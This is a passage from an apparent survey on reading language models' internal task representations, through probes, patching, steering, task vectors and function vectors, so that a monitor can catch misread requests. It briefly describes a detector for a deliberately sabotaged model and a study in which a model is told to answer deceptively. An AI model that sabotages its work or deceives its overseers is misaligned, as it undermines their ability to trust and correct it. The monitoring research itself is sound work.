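# Reading internal task representations to catch misunderstood requests

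## What it means for a model to misunderstand a request

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude take instructions in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. A model therefore has to infer what task the person wants done, and it may infer the wrong one. Researchers can look for the inferred task in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Some patterns in these activations represent that task (task vectors and function vectors are the best-known examples). A monitor that could read such patterns might catch a misreading before the model answers. How well this can work depends partly on the kind of misreading, because "the model misunderstood" can mean several different things.

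Suppose a teacher pastes in three names, Maria Lopez, Zoe Brown and Adam Young, and types "Put these in alphabetical order." The teacher is making a class register and wants them by surname, which puts Zoe Brown first and Adam Young last. By first name the order is exactly the reverse. The model answers with Adam Young at the top. The intended task was to sort by surname, sorting by first name is a competing task that fits the same words, and at least four things could have gone wrong:

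1. The model inferred the wrong task. Its internal state represents sorting by first name, and it sorted flawlessly.
2. The model was torn between tasks. Its internal state gives weight to both ways of sorting, and the answer came down on one side, perhaps only just.
3. The model inferred the right task and didn't act on it. Its activations represent sorting by surname, but the answer follows first names anyway.
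4. The model inferred the right task and carried it out badly. It set about sorting by surname and lost its place in the alphabet.

("Infer" claims nothing about conscious understanding. The inferred task is whichever task the internal state represents.)

With a longer list, bad execution would usually be easy to spot, since the result would fit neither order. But a wrong task, a near-tie between tasks and a right task left unused can all produce exactly the same answer, so the answer alone can't distinguish them. Rewording the request helps a little, because a near-tie should occasionally resolve in favor of the other task.

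These failures also need different repairs, since a clarifying question settles a near-tie but does nothing for bad sorting. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, make a similar point about models that move around text-based grid worlds. Information about the state of the world often showed up more reliably inside the model than in its behaviour, so some failures came from not acting correctly on information the model had. The distinction is clearer in the commercial robots examined in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026), where a large model interprets the instruction and a separate component turns its output into movement. Sometimes the large model loses the user's intent, and sometimes it gets the intent right but the second component attaches a different meaning to its output. A language model doesn't split understanding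 and action between separate pieces of software as these robots do, so telling the failures apart requires looking at its activations.

A model sometimes seems to represent the right task internally but not act on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave small open models messages in which someone shares a thing they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The models' activations differed depending on which the person wanted, yet some of the models still offered feedback to people who wanted only recognition.

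### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

The teacher's request is ambiguous, meaning it has more than one reasonable reading. An underspecified request has a clear aim but lacks information needed to carry it out. "Email the register to the new head" leaves little doubt about the task, but the model doesn't have the new head's address.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification by the step at which each arises. A model first parses the request into a problem, with some known values, some constraints and an unknown, and then solves it. Ambiguity arises in parsing, when the text yields several possible problems, while underspecification arises in solving, when the problem is definite but the unknown has no determinate value. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. This parses only as y =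 x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, but nobody can work out y because the text never gives x₀.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for underspecified requests. A request is underspecified if the answer is not the same in every complete state of affairs that fits the prompt. For example, a model told only that an animal can swim can't choose between a penguin and a dolphin. The amount of missing information is the size of the smallest set of further facts that would always settle the answer.

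Real requests can be hard to classify as either ambiguous or underspecified. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps in workplace instructions into goals, constraints, inputs and context. It lists "Book a reasonable flight" as a missing constraint because the budget is unknown, but "reasonable" could just as well be called ambiguous. Usage in the field also varies. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts a word with several possible referents as a kind of underspecification. The distinction is still worth keeping, because the two kinds of request leave different amounts of evidence in the text.

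A reader can trace an ambiguity to particular words in the request, such as "alphabetical order" applied to two-part names, and list the possible readings. Missing information leaves no such words to examine, and the request may seem complete without it. Pu and colleagues encountered this problem when they built a test set by deleting details from well-specified tasks. Deleting the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request for all users, which is a valid task but not the intended one. They had to filter out such cases, and classed 18 of 233 shortened office tasks as new tasks in their own right.

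The answer may not reveal the gap either, because a model can guess correctly. Huang and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen3-30B, multiple-choice medical cases with part of the patient's information withheld and no chance to ask questions. It still answered 58 to 69% of them correctly, depending on the question set, compared with 86 to 91% when it had the full information. They add that in a longer conversation, an assumption made at an early turn affects everything after it and may become visible only in the final answer. Models also rarely ask for clarification. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that research agents mostly answer underspecified queries without noting that anything is missing.

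A visible trace does not guarantee detection. Pu and colleagues also found that agents sometimes noticed when a detail was deleted, but often made confident wrong assumptions when it was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file". This difference is probably even larger for a monitor. An ambiguous request might produce two competing task representations, which a monitor could look for, while an underspecified request might produce a single clear one, with no sign that anything is missing.

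### The machinery

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "photoperiodism" may take several. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, from a dozen in a small model to many dozens in a large one. Each layer adjusts the vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output.

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Layers add to it rather than replace it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer L is, leaving out some rescaling,

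h(L) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], for k from 1 to L,

where h(0) is the vector the token started with, Attn(k) is what layer k's attention heads add, and MLP(k) is what its other main component adds. Because the contributions sum, a researcher can take the stream apart and ask which component supplied what.

An attention head moves information to the current token position by computing a weight for each earlier position and copying a weighted mixture of their contents. In the sequence A B C A B, a head in an early layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position holding C also records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer gives a high weight to the position marked as following B and copies C from it, which makes C more likely as the next token. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

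In-context learning is doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model will usually continue with "small". Each complete pair is called a demonstration. The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations, which makes such prompts convenient for studying inferred tasks.

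Three tools do most of the work of reading and testing what the model represents.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations from a thousand requests to sort by surname and a thousand to sort by first name, then fit weights that distinguish the two groups. A linear probe computes little more than a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so if it succeeds, the label is fairly easy to read from the activations.

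Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures what changes. One could run the teacher's prompt with "by surname" added, save the residual stream at the last token in some layer, and paste it into a run of the original prompt. If the output switches to surname order, the pasted activation carries something that the model uses. Researchers usually score the patch by how much it changes some output measure, such as how much more probable "Zoe" is than "Adam" as the first word.

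Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common method subtracts the average activation on first-name requests from the average on surname requests to get a vector v, then replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues report that such directions reliably shift traits like a model's tendency to refuse requests, but warn that a direction found on one kind of data, or in one model, may fail on another.

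### A readable label may play no part in the answer

A probe can predict "sort by surname" with 99% accuracy even if the model isn't sorting by surname, because the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may mostly detect the specific word and get the category as a by-product. A probe for surname-sorting could likewise be detecting the word "register". A flexible enough probe can also fit noise, so researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. Even a probe that passes this check may be reading information that no later layer uses.

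Huang and Chang (2025) show the last problem clearly in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a 12-layer image model to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe given only the activations from the patch under one shape could predict the number of shapes in the whole picture with over 90% accuracy. Yet replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but moving one shape's activations from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture made the model answer "two".

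Something similar happens in a language model, though less starkly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then split the direction used by a truth probe on the model into smaller features. Removing features that affected both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. So the features that matter most to the probe have some effect on the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

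To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, one can patch or steer the activations, or delete the probe's direction from them, and see whether behaviour changes. If it does, the model probably uses the information, provided a deletion didn't also damage something else. Unchanged behaviour doesn't rule this out, since the model may hold the same information in a second place.

For some purposes, such as raising an alarm, this matters little. Barez and colleagues describe a simple linear detector that identified, almost without error, the inputs on which a deliberately sabotaged model was about to misbehave. Such an alarm is useful whatever the model does with the numbers the detector reads. Telling the four failures apart requires more evidence. Suppose a probe indicates that the task is to sort by surname, but the model sorts by first name. The model may have represented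 the right task and failed to act on it, or it may have inferred the wrong task while the probe picked up a stray cue in the wording. The probe's score is the same in both cases, and only an intervention can help decide between them.

### What activations cannot show

Two teachers might type the same request with the same three names, one wanting them ordered by surname and the other by first name. The model receives identical text, so its activations are identical until the first word of its reply. Whatever task it has inferred, it has probably failed one of them, and even a perfect reading of its internal state could not show which. *Before the Choice* (2026) explains that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains the activations that follow, so they hold no knowledge that was absent from the input. Reading them can show how the model has organised the request, but not which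 order a teacher wanted if the request left that out.

Detecting a mismatch between the inferred and intended task therefore requires evidence of what the user wants beyond the model's internal state. In an experiment, the researcher knows the intended task because they wrote the prompts with it in mind. In ordinary use, the evidence might come from the user's answer to a clarifying question or from an angry follow-up message. Sometimes the prompt is enough, as when the teacher writes "by surname" and the internal state represents sorting by first name.

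Formal work on intent has the same requirement. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) defines a model as comprehending intent if it gives the same distribution of responses to prompts with the same intent and different distributions to prompts with different intents. To apply this definition, someone has to supply a ground-truth map from prompts to intents. The map gives each prompt a single intent, so it can't represent the case of the two teachers. The definition also deliberately tests consistency rather than correctness, so a model would pass if it sorted by first name whenever people asked for surnames and by surname whenever they asked for first names.

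Uncertainty between tasks is easier to detect than misunderstanding, because both of the readings being compared are represented inside the model. If the activations give similar weight to sorting by surname and sorting by first name, a monitor can flag that without information about which order the teacher wants, and the flag is correct either way. Building the detector still requires labelled examples, and the two weights have to be ones the model actually uses. The detector also misses cases where an ambiguous request leads the model to represent only the wrong reading. If the teacher wants surname order and the model represents only sorting by first name, the monitor will find no more uncertainty than in a model that understood the request.

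## Task vectors and function vectors

A model that has inferred what task a prompt sets must represent that task somewhere in its activations before it answers. In 2023, two research groups found that, for simple tasks, much of this information sits at the last token of the prompt and can be copied. When they saved one vector from a prompt full of demonstrations and inserted it into a prompt with none, the model often did the demonstrated task anyway. The two groups named these vectors task vectors and function vectors. Most attempts to read a model's inferred task build on one or the other.

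Later work has found that the vectors work less reliably across models than the 2023 papers suggested, and that some tasks don't fit into a single vector. A vector can also pass the usual tests while encoding a different task from the one in the demonstrations. This is the most serious problem for catching misread requests, because a monitor built on such a vector would detect the wrong task.

### Task vectors

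Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They proposed that the model handles such a prompt in two stages. The early layers compress the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query x (here "Corn"). If T is the whole model, A the compression and f the application, then

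T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S).

This is a stronger claim than it may seem. Attention heads can look back at every demonstration in every layer, so nothing forces the model to summarise them first. It could compare "Corn" with each example directly and never form anything like a description of the task. To test the claim, Hendel and colleagues had to pull the two stages apart, which they did as follows:

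1. Write a prompt with demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Plum", in place of the real one. The vector then can't contain anything about "Corn". (They also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, which worked poorly.)
2. Run the model and save the hidden state at the final arrow after layer L, meaning the value of the residual stream at that point. This is the task vector.
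3. Run the model on a new prompt containing only "Corn →", and overwrite the hidden state at the arrow after layer L with the saved vector. The later layers now have no demonstrations to look at, so they can get the task only from the vector.
4. Try this for different values of L on a separate set of examples and keep the layer that gives the best accuracy.

The experiments covered seven open models (three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J) and 18 tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a French word or naming a country's capital. Every answer was a single token. The best layer was at a similar intermediate point across model sizes. With the vector, models kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither vector nor demonstrations, they reached only 10 to 20%.

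Results varied widely around those averages. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 0.80 with demonstrations, 0.74 with the vector and 0.19 with neither, which is about typical. But when Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish, its accuracy was 0.76 with demonstrations and only 0.26 with the vector. Occasionally the vector did better than the demonstrations it came from. On finding the next letter, GPT-J scored 1.00 with the vector and 0.86 with demonstrations.

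Hendel and colleagues also checked whether the vector depends on the particular examples in the prompt. They extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, and each task formed its own cluster. This suggests that a monitor could identify the task by finding which cluster a new vector falls into.

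In the experiment most relevant to misunderstood requests, the researchers gave the model demonstrations of one task and injected the vector of another. When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into the past tense ("go → went") and the vector came from prompts that turned them into gerunds ("go → going"), the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. When the demonstrations picked the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts that picked the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. When the demonstrations called for the next letter and the vector came from prompts that called for a capital letter, the model gave the capital 77% of the time.

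So in these cases the vector mostly determined which task the model performed, even when the input contained clear evidence for another task. If a model formed the wrong task vector on its own, the result would probably be the first of the four failures, a competent answer to the wrong task. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because the researchers inserted the wrong vector themselves.

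### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) started with a similar method. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to prompts that contained only a new word. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for the parts of the model that had added the task information to the hidden state, hoping to build a cleaner vector directly from the outputs of those parts. They looked only at attention heads, since only these move information between tokens.

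Antonyms make a good worked example. The method begins with prompts such as "hot → cold, tall → short, fast → slow, big →", though the real ones usually had ten demonstrations. Todd and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer highest. For each attention head j, they recorded the output a(j, p) at the last token of each prompt p and averaged it over all the prompts for the task t:

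ā(j, t) = mean of a(j, p) over the prompts p for task t.

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so this gives 448 average outputs for antonyms. Most of them have little to do with the task. To find the ones that matter, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers, giving prompts like "hot → slow, tall → cold, fast → short, big →". This makes the model less likely to answer "small".

They then ran the model on the shuffled prompt again while replacing the output of a single head with its average from the good prompts. If that head carries information about the task, the correct answer should become more likely. The causal indirect effect of head j on a shuffled prompt p̃ is the size of the increase:

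CIE(j, p̃) = P(correct answer | p̃, with a(j, p̃) replaced by ā(j, t)) − P(correct answer | p̃).

Suppose the probability of "small" is 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement. The head's effect on this prompt is then 0.06. The average indirect effect is the mean over all the shuffled prompts for a task, and then over all the tasks:

AIE(j) = (1/|T|) Σ [ (1/|P̃(t)|) Σ CIE(j, p̃) ],

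where the inner sum covers the shuffled prompts P̃(t) for task t and the outer sum covers the set of tasks T.

The heads with the highest averages make up the set H. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in GPT-J, 20 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 50 in both GPT-NeoX and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

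v(t) = Σ ā(j, t), for j in H.

The indirect effect is averaged over all tasks, so the set of heads H is the same for antonyms, capitals and plurals, and only the heads' outputs change. In GPT-J, the chosen heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) breaks function vectors down into contributions from individual examples.

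To use the vector, one adds it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the model, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the hidden state. For antonyms in GPT-J, adding the vector gave 48.2% accuracy on prompts with no demonstrations, about double the accuracy achieved with the averaged hidden state. It also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continues "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym of x, but it did so 67.7% of the time with the vector added. It gave antonyms 52.7% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for".

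Over six tasks, including antonyms, the average accuracies were as follows.

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten good demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers. Accuracy over all queries would be lower. On 34 further tasks, without demonstrations, GPT-J reached 46.1% and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%.

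One way to find out what a vector encodes is to convert it into vocabulary words and read the top ones. For GPT-J's antonym vector, these are "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which hint at the task. But the vector for translating English into French gives nonsense, and a new vector built to match only the antonym vector's top 100 words produced antonyms just 4.8% of the time. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found the same problem in six newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some vectors made a model do a task with over 90% accuracy but still converted into incoherent lists of words.

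Function vectors also combine to some extent. For lists of countries such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the first country's capital, added the vector for copying the last item and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from demonstrations of that task and 32% for the demonstrations themselves. The same arithmetic produced the antonym of a list's last word only 7% of the time. Where the arithmetic works, it suggests that a vector may have separate parts for which item to use and what to do with it.

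This paper contains an early hint that a vector may carry more than its demonstrations showed. The English-to-French demonstrations translated single words, but when Todd and colleagues added the vector partway through an English sentence, GPT-J sometimes gave the French word and then continued in French. One could describe the encoded task as "translate this word" or as "switch to French", and single-word accuracy is the same either way.

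A task vector comes from a single prompt, so in principle one could extract it from a request as it arrives. A function vector is an average over many prompts whose task the researcher already knows, so monitoring a single request would require reading the same heads' outputs on that request and comparing them with stored vectors for known tasks. Real requests also tend to contain instructions rather than lists of word pairs. Function vectors can be extracted from instructions too, but *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that these come from partly different heads than function vectors extracted from examples.

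### Which heads drive in-context learning

Induction heads are the copying heads that complete A B C A B with C. For some years they were the leading explanation of in-context learning, so it was unclear how much the heads behind function vectors mattered. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on how strongly it copies and on its causal effect in Todd and colleagues' test, and defined function vector heads as the top 2% by causal effect. They then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over many tasks, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

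Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling function vector heads lowered accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Disabling induction heads also lowered accuracy somewhat, mostly because the two kinds of heads overlap. Few heads rank in the top 2% on both measures, but heads that score high on one tend to score fairly high on the other. When induction heads were disabled but the top function vector heads were spared, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as they did with random heads disabled. Disabling function vector heads still caused a large drop when the top induction heads were spared. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

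Earlier work reached a different answer partly because it measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter more for that measure in all but the smallest models Yin and Steinhardt tested, but function vector heads matter more for doing a task from demonstrations.

Induction heads and function vector heads also seem to be related. In the Pythia models, whose training checkpoints are public, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appear at around step 16,000 and keep getting stronger until training ends. Many of them began as induction heads and lost that behaviour as they gained the new one, but no function vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism.

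This makes function vector heads a sensible place to look for the inferred task, since removing them makes a model much worse at the demonstrated task. But not all heads that respond to the task support the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models pairs of digits labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7". Wang selected heads whose contribution depended on the demonstrated labels, tested whether each supported or opposed the correct label, and found many of both. Removing the opposing heads, which Wang calls "cancellers", raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

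In the smallest of these models, on rules like the one above, removing the supporting heads reduced the model's preference for the correct label, measured as a difference in log-probability, by 0.25. Removing the opposing heads increased it by 0.29, and removing both groups changed almost nothing. A researcher who tested only the whole set would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant to the answer. The roles also depended on the task. One group of heads opposed correct answers on one set of rules but supported them on antonyms.

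These models were poor at the rules. The smallest chose correctly between two labels 54.6% of the time before the opposing heads were removed, and 61.4% after. The balance may differ in a model that is good at its task. Still, the result is a reason for caution about function vectors. Todd and colleagues select the heads that do most to restore the correct answer, so their vectors probably leave out most of the opposing heads. A monitor that read only the selected heads might detect a clear representation of the right task in a model that was about to answer wrongly.

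### How well the 2023 results have held up

The original papers tested a few models, all now old. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of vector on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 tasks of the same simple kind. For each model and task, they measured how much of the model's accuracy with five demonstrations a vector could recover without any demonstrations.

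| Method | Pairs reaching 50% of five-demonstration accuracy | Pairs reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search for better settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because each one uses the best layer for that model and task. They don't directly contradict the 2023 figures, since a method that recovers 80 to 90% on average will often miss a 90% threshold. But task vectors recovered less than half in nearly a third of the pairs, which the early averages gave little reason to expect. They did work fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

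The idea that a few heads carry the task needs the most revision. Da Silva and colleagues found that it holds up reasonably well for some tasks, such as translating into English, but translating out of English took more heads. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the function vector for capitals had no real effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. On average, training after pretraining, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, improved results with function vectors and worsened them with task vectors. Nearly everyone uses models that have had such training, so results from base models may not be a good guide.

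A model may still represent a task even if a vector for that task fails to work. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, using a simpler method that subtracts the average hidden state without demonstrations from the average with them. The vectors worked best where the model could already do some of the task with neither demonstrations nor a vector (the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model). On the task of naming a thing's category, accuracy was 0.902 in base Gemma-2-9B and 0.085 in base Llama-3.1-8B. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. But weak ability can't explain all the failures that Da Silva and colleagues found, because they measured each model against its own performance with demonstrations.

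Some models may not store the task in one place. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, mainly fitting a linear function to example points. Task vectors emerged, and inserting one in a three-layer model brought the average squared error down to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. But the vectors were often weak and mixed with information about the query, and in deeper models the task information seemed to be spread across layers. The vectors also depended on the format of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found no sign of a task vector when the prompt had a separator between each input and output, like the arrow that Hendel and colleagues used.

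They fixed this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model when a vector taken from a chosen position is enough to do the task. The models then formed strong task vectors at that position and still learned from demonstrations about as well as before. Nobody has shown that this would work in a large language model, but it suggests training models to keep the inferred task in a known place instead of searching for it afterward.

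### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. In a simplified transformer that they analyse mathematically, a model given demonstrations with inputs x₁, x₂, … and outputs y₁, y₂, … effectively estimates a matrix W that maps inputs to outputs. Given only one blended demonstration, with input x̄ and output ȳ, its estimate is proportional to ȳx̄ᵀ. This is a hard limit, because ȳx̄ᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that every input produces an output along the same line, in this case the direction of ȳ.

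A rank-one matrix can't swap two nonzero vectors x and y unless y = x or y = −x. Suppose W is a rank-one matrix with Wx = y and Wy = x. Every output of W is a multiple of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Then Wy = cWx = c²x, and since Wy = x, c must be 1 or −1.

To test whether real language models have the same limitation, Dong and colleagues combined simple tasks with their inverses. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", for example, the task is to switch the case of each letter. Llama-7B did this perfectly from ten demonstrations, but with a task vector its accuracy was 0.55, little better than choosing the case at random. It usually produced the right letter, but often in the wrong case. Task vectors for the separate directions were much more accurate, scoring 0.91 for capitalising and 0.99 for the reverse.

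Other pairs of tasks show a similar drop. Switching between present-tense verbs and gerunds fell from 0.80 with demonstrations to 0.41 with the vector, and switching between English and Italian fell from 0.70 to 0.47. Some of the remaining cases are weaker evidence because the model did poorly even with demonstrations. For example, it scored only 0.52 with them on switching between the present and past tense.

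The theory predicts two exceptions, and both appeared. Copying a letter corresponds to y = x, and the vector scored 0.98 on it. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case y = −x, where the vector scored 0.73, against 0.83 with demonstrations. The antonym result supports the theory less convincingly, since it's doubtful that a model represents "sad" as literally the negative of "happy". The vector may also have worked there because "give the opposite" is a very familiar task, with the same rule in both directions. The proof covers only rank-one matrices, so extending the theory to Llama-7B relies on the conjecture and these experiments.

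Using several vectors, in case one holds too little, gave Dong and colleagues a small gain. In prompts with four demonstrations, replacing the hidden state at every arrow rather than only at the last one raised Llama-13B's accuracy on the combined tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%. Training the vector instead of extracting it doesn't help much either. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026) reports that fixed vectors of both kinds hit a provable limit on two-way mappings between words. A vector can take over general rules from the prompt, but not arbitrary pairings. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that demonstrations affect the hidden state differently for different queries, which no constant vector can reproduce.

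This limits what one can infer from a task vector. A model that switches case perfectly must represent the task somehow, but someone looking only at its task vector would find something closer to "same letter, either case". The vector captures only part of the inferred task, and the missing part may be what distinguishes the intended task from a competing one.

### Vectors that pass the checks and encode another task

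To validate an extracted vector, researchers usually check that the model can do the task from demonstrations, that separate batches of prompts yield nearly the same vector, and that injecting the vector improves accuracy on prompts without demonstrations. Passing these checks shows that the model is competent and that the vector is stable and has an effect, but it doesn't establish which task the vector encodes.

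A 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, described in a forum post, shows how badly this can fail. The task was to shift a month forward by a fixed number of months, k. With k = 3, the demonstrations might be "March → June" and "November → February", and the right answer for April is July. The experimenters used Todd and colleagues' method to extract function vectors for all twelve shifts, 0 to 11. They repeated this with six different sets of months in the demonstrations, with the same number of demonstrations in each prompt.

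The vectors passed all three checks. The model could do the shifts when given demonstrations. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 (1 means they point in the same direction). Even the worst set of vectors raised the model's accuracy without demonstrations from 0.08 to 0.26.

But when the experimenters looked at the outputs, they found that many of the vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the shift was supposed to be. They measured this with a margin, the share of outputs that were correct minus the share that were neighbouring months. A margin of +1 means the vector always produces the intended shift, and −1 means it always produces a neighbour. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the correct answer is itself a neighbour or very close to one.

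| Months in the demonstrations | Average distinct months per prompt | Accuracy from demonstrations on the hardest shift | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

With the September-to-December vectors, 95% of the outputs were neighbouring months. When the query was also one of those four months, every output was a neighbour, for a margin of −1. The vectors therefore didn't fail only on months they hadn't come from.

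The rise in accuracy was misleading because it was an average over all twelve shifts. Without a vector, the model repeats the month it is given, which is correct only for a shift of 0 and so scores 1 in 12, or 0.08. A vector that is right only on shifts of 0, 1 and 11 scores 3 in 12, or 0.25, which is almost exactly what the worst set achieved.

The bad vectors did better on the other checks. Prompts with fewer distinct months were easier for the model, so its accuracy on the hardest shift was higher for all four sets with negative margins than for the two with positive margins. The vectors from restricted sets were also slightly more stable (about 0.99, against 0.98 for the full set). None of the 672 combinations of injection layer and strength gave the bad vectors a positive margin.

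The post attributes this to the small number of distinct examples. Nine demonstrations that keep repeating the same three months may not be enough to identify the shift, and "next month" and "previous month" are similar, familiar tasks. This can't be the full explanation, because the model usually applied the correct shift when given the same kind of prompt, even to months that were not in the demonstrations. The vectors for all twelve shifts were also mostly the same, with only a small correction for the number of months. The vector may capture the general task of moving along the calendar, while the model gets the exact number of months from the demonstrations in some other way.

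The evidence is limited to one forum post about one model and one family of tasks. The sets with negative margins were also all runs of consecutive months, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of using few distinct months from the effect of using months that are close together. Even the vectors from all twelve months had a margin of only +0.35. Task vectors extracted with Hendel and colleagues' method couldn't serve as a comparison, because they failed on the middle shifts whichever months the demonstrations used.

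If the result holds more widely, a monitor that read these vectors would raise false alarms about the first kind of failure. It would report that the model had inferred "name a neighbouring month" when the model had inferred the right task and was about to do it correctly. Someone could also make the reverse mistake by extracting a vector from a narrow set of prompts, labelling it with the task they had in mind, and using it to certify that a model had understood a request when it had not.

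A better check is to name a competing task and score the vector only on queries where the two tasks give different answers. Hendel and colleagues' conflict test worked roughly like this, since it counted how often the model did the injected task rather than the demonstrated one. For the teacher's register, a vector for sorting by surname should be tested on lists where surname order and first-name order differ, and its demonstrations should include a wide variety of names. This adds little work, because researchers already inject vectors to measure accuracy and would only need to score the outputs differently. But someone has to think of the right competing task in advance. Nobody did in the month experiment, and the experimenters noticed the neighbouring months only when they read the outputs.

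## Whether the same task is represented the same way in different prompts

Nearly all the vectors described so far come from demonstrations, but people mostly write instructions. The teacher with the class register types one sentence, not ten sorted lists. To recognise the task the model infers from that sentence, a monitor needs a representation that stays similar when the prompt presents the task differently. Function vectors change a lot with the form of the prompt. Other internal signs of the task change less, but they seem to have less influence on the answer.

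### From demonstrations to instructions

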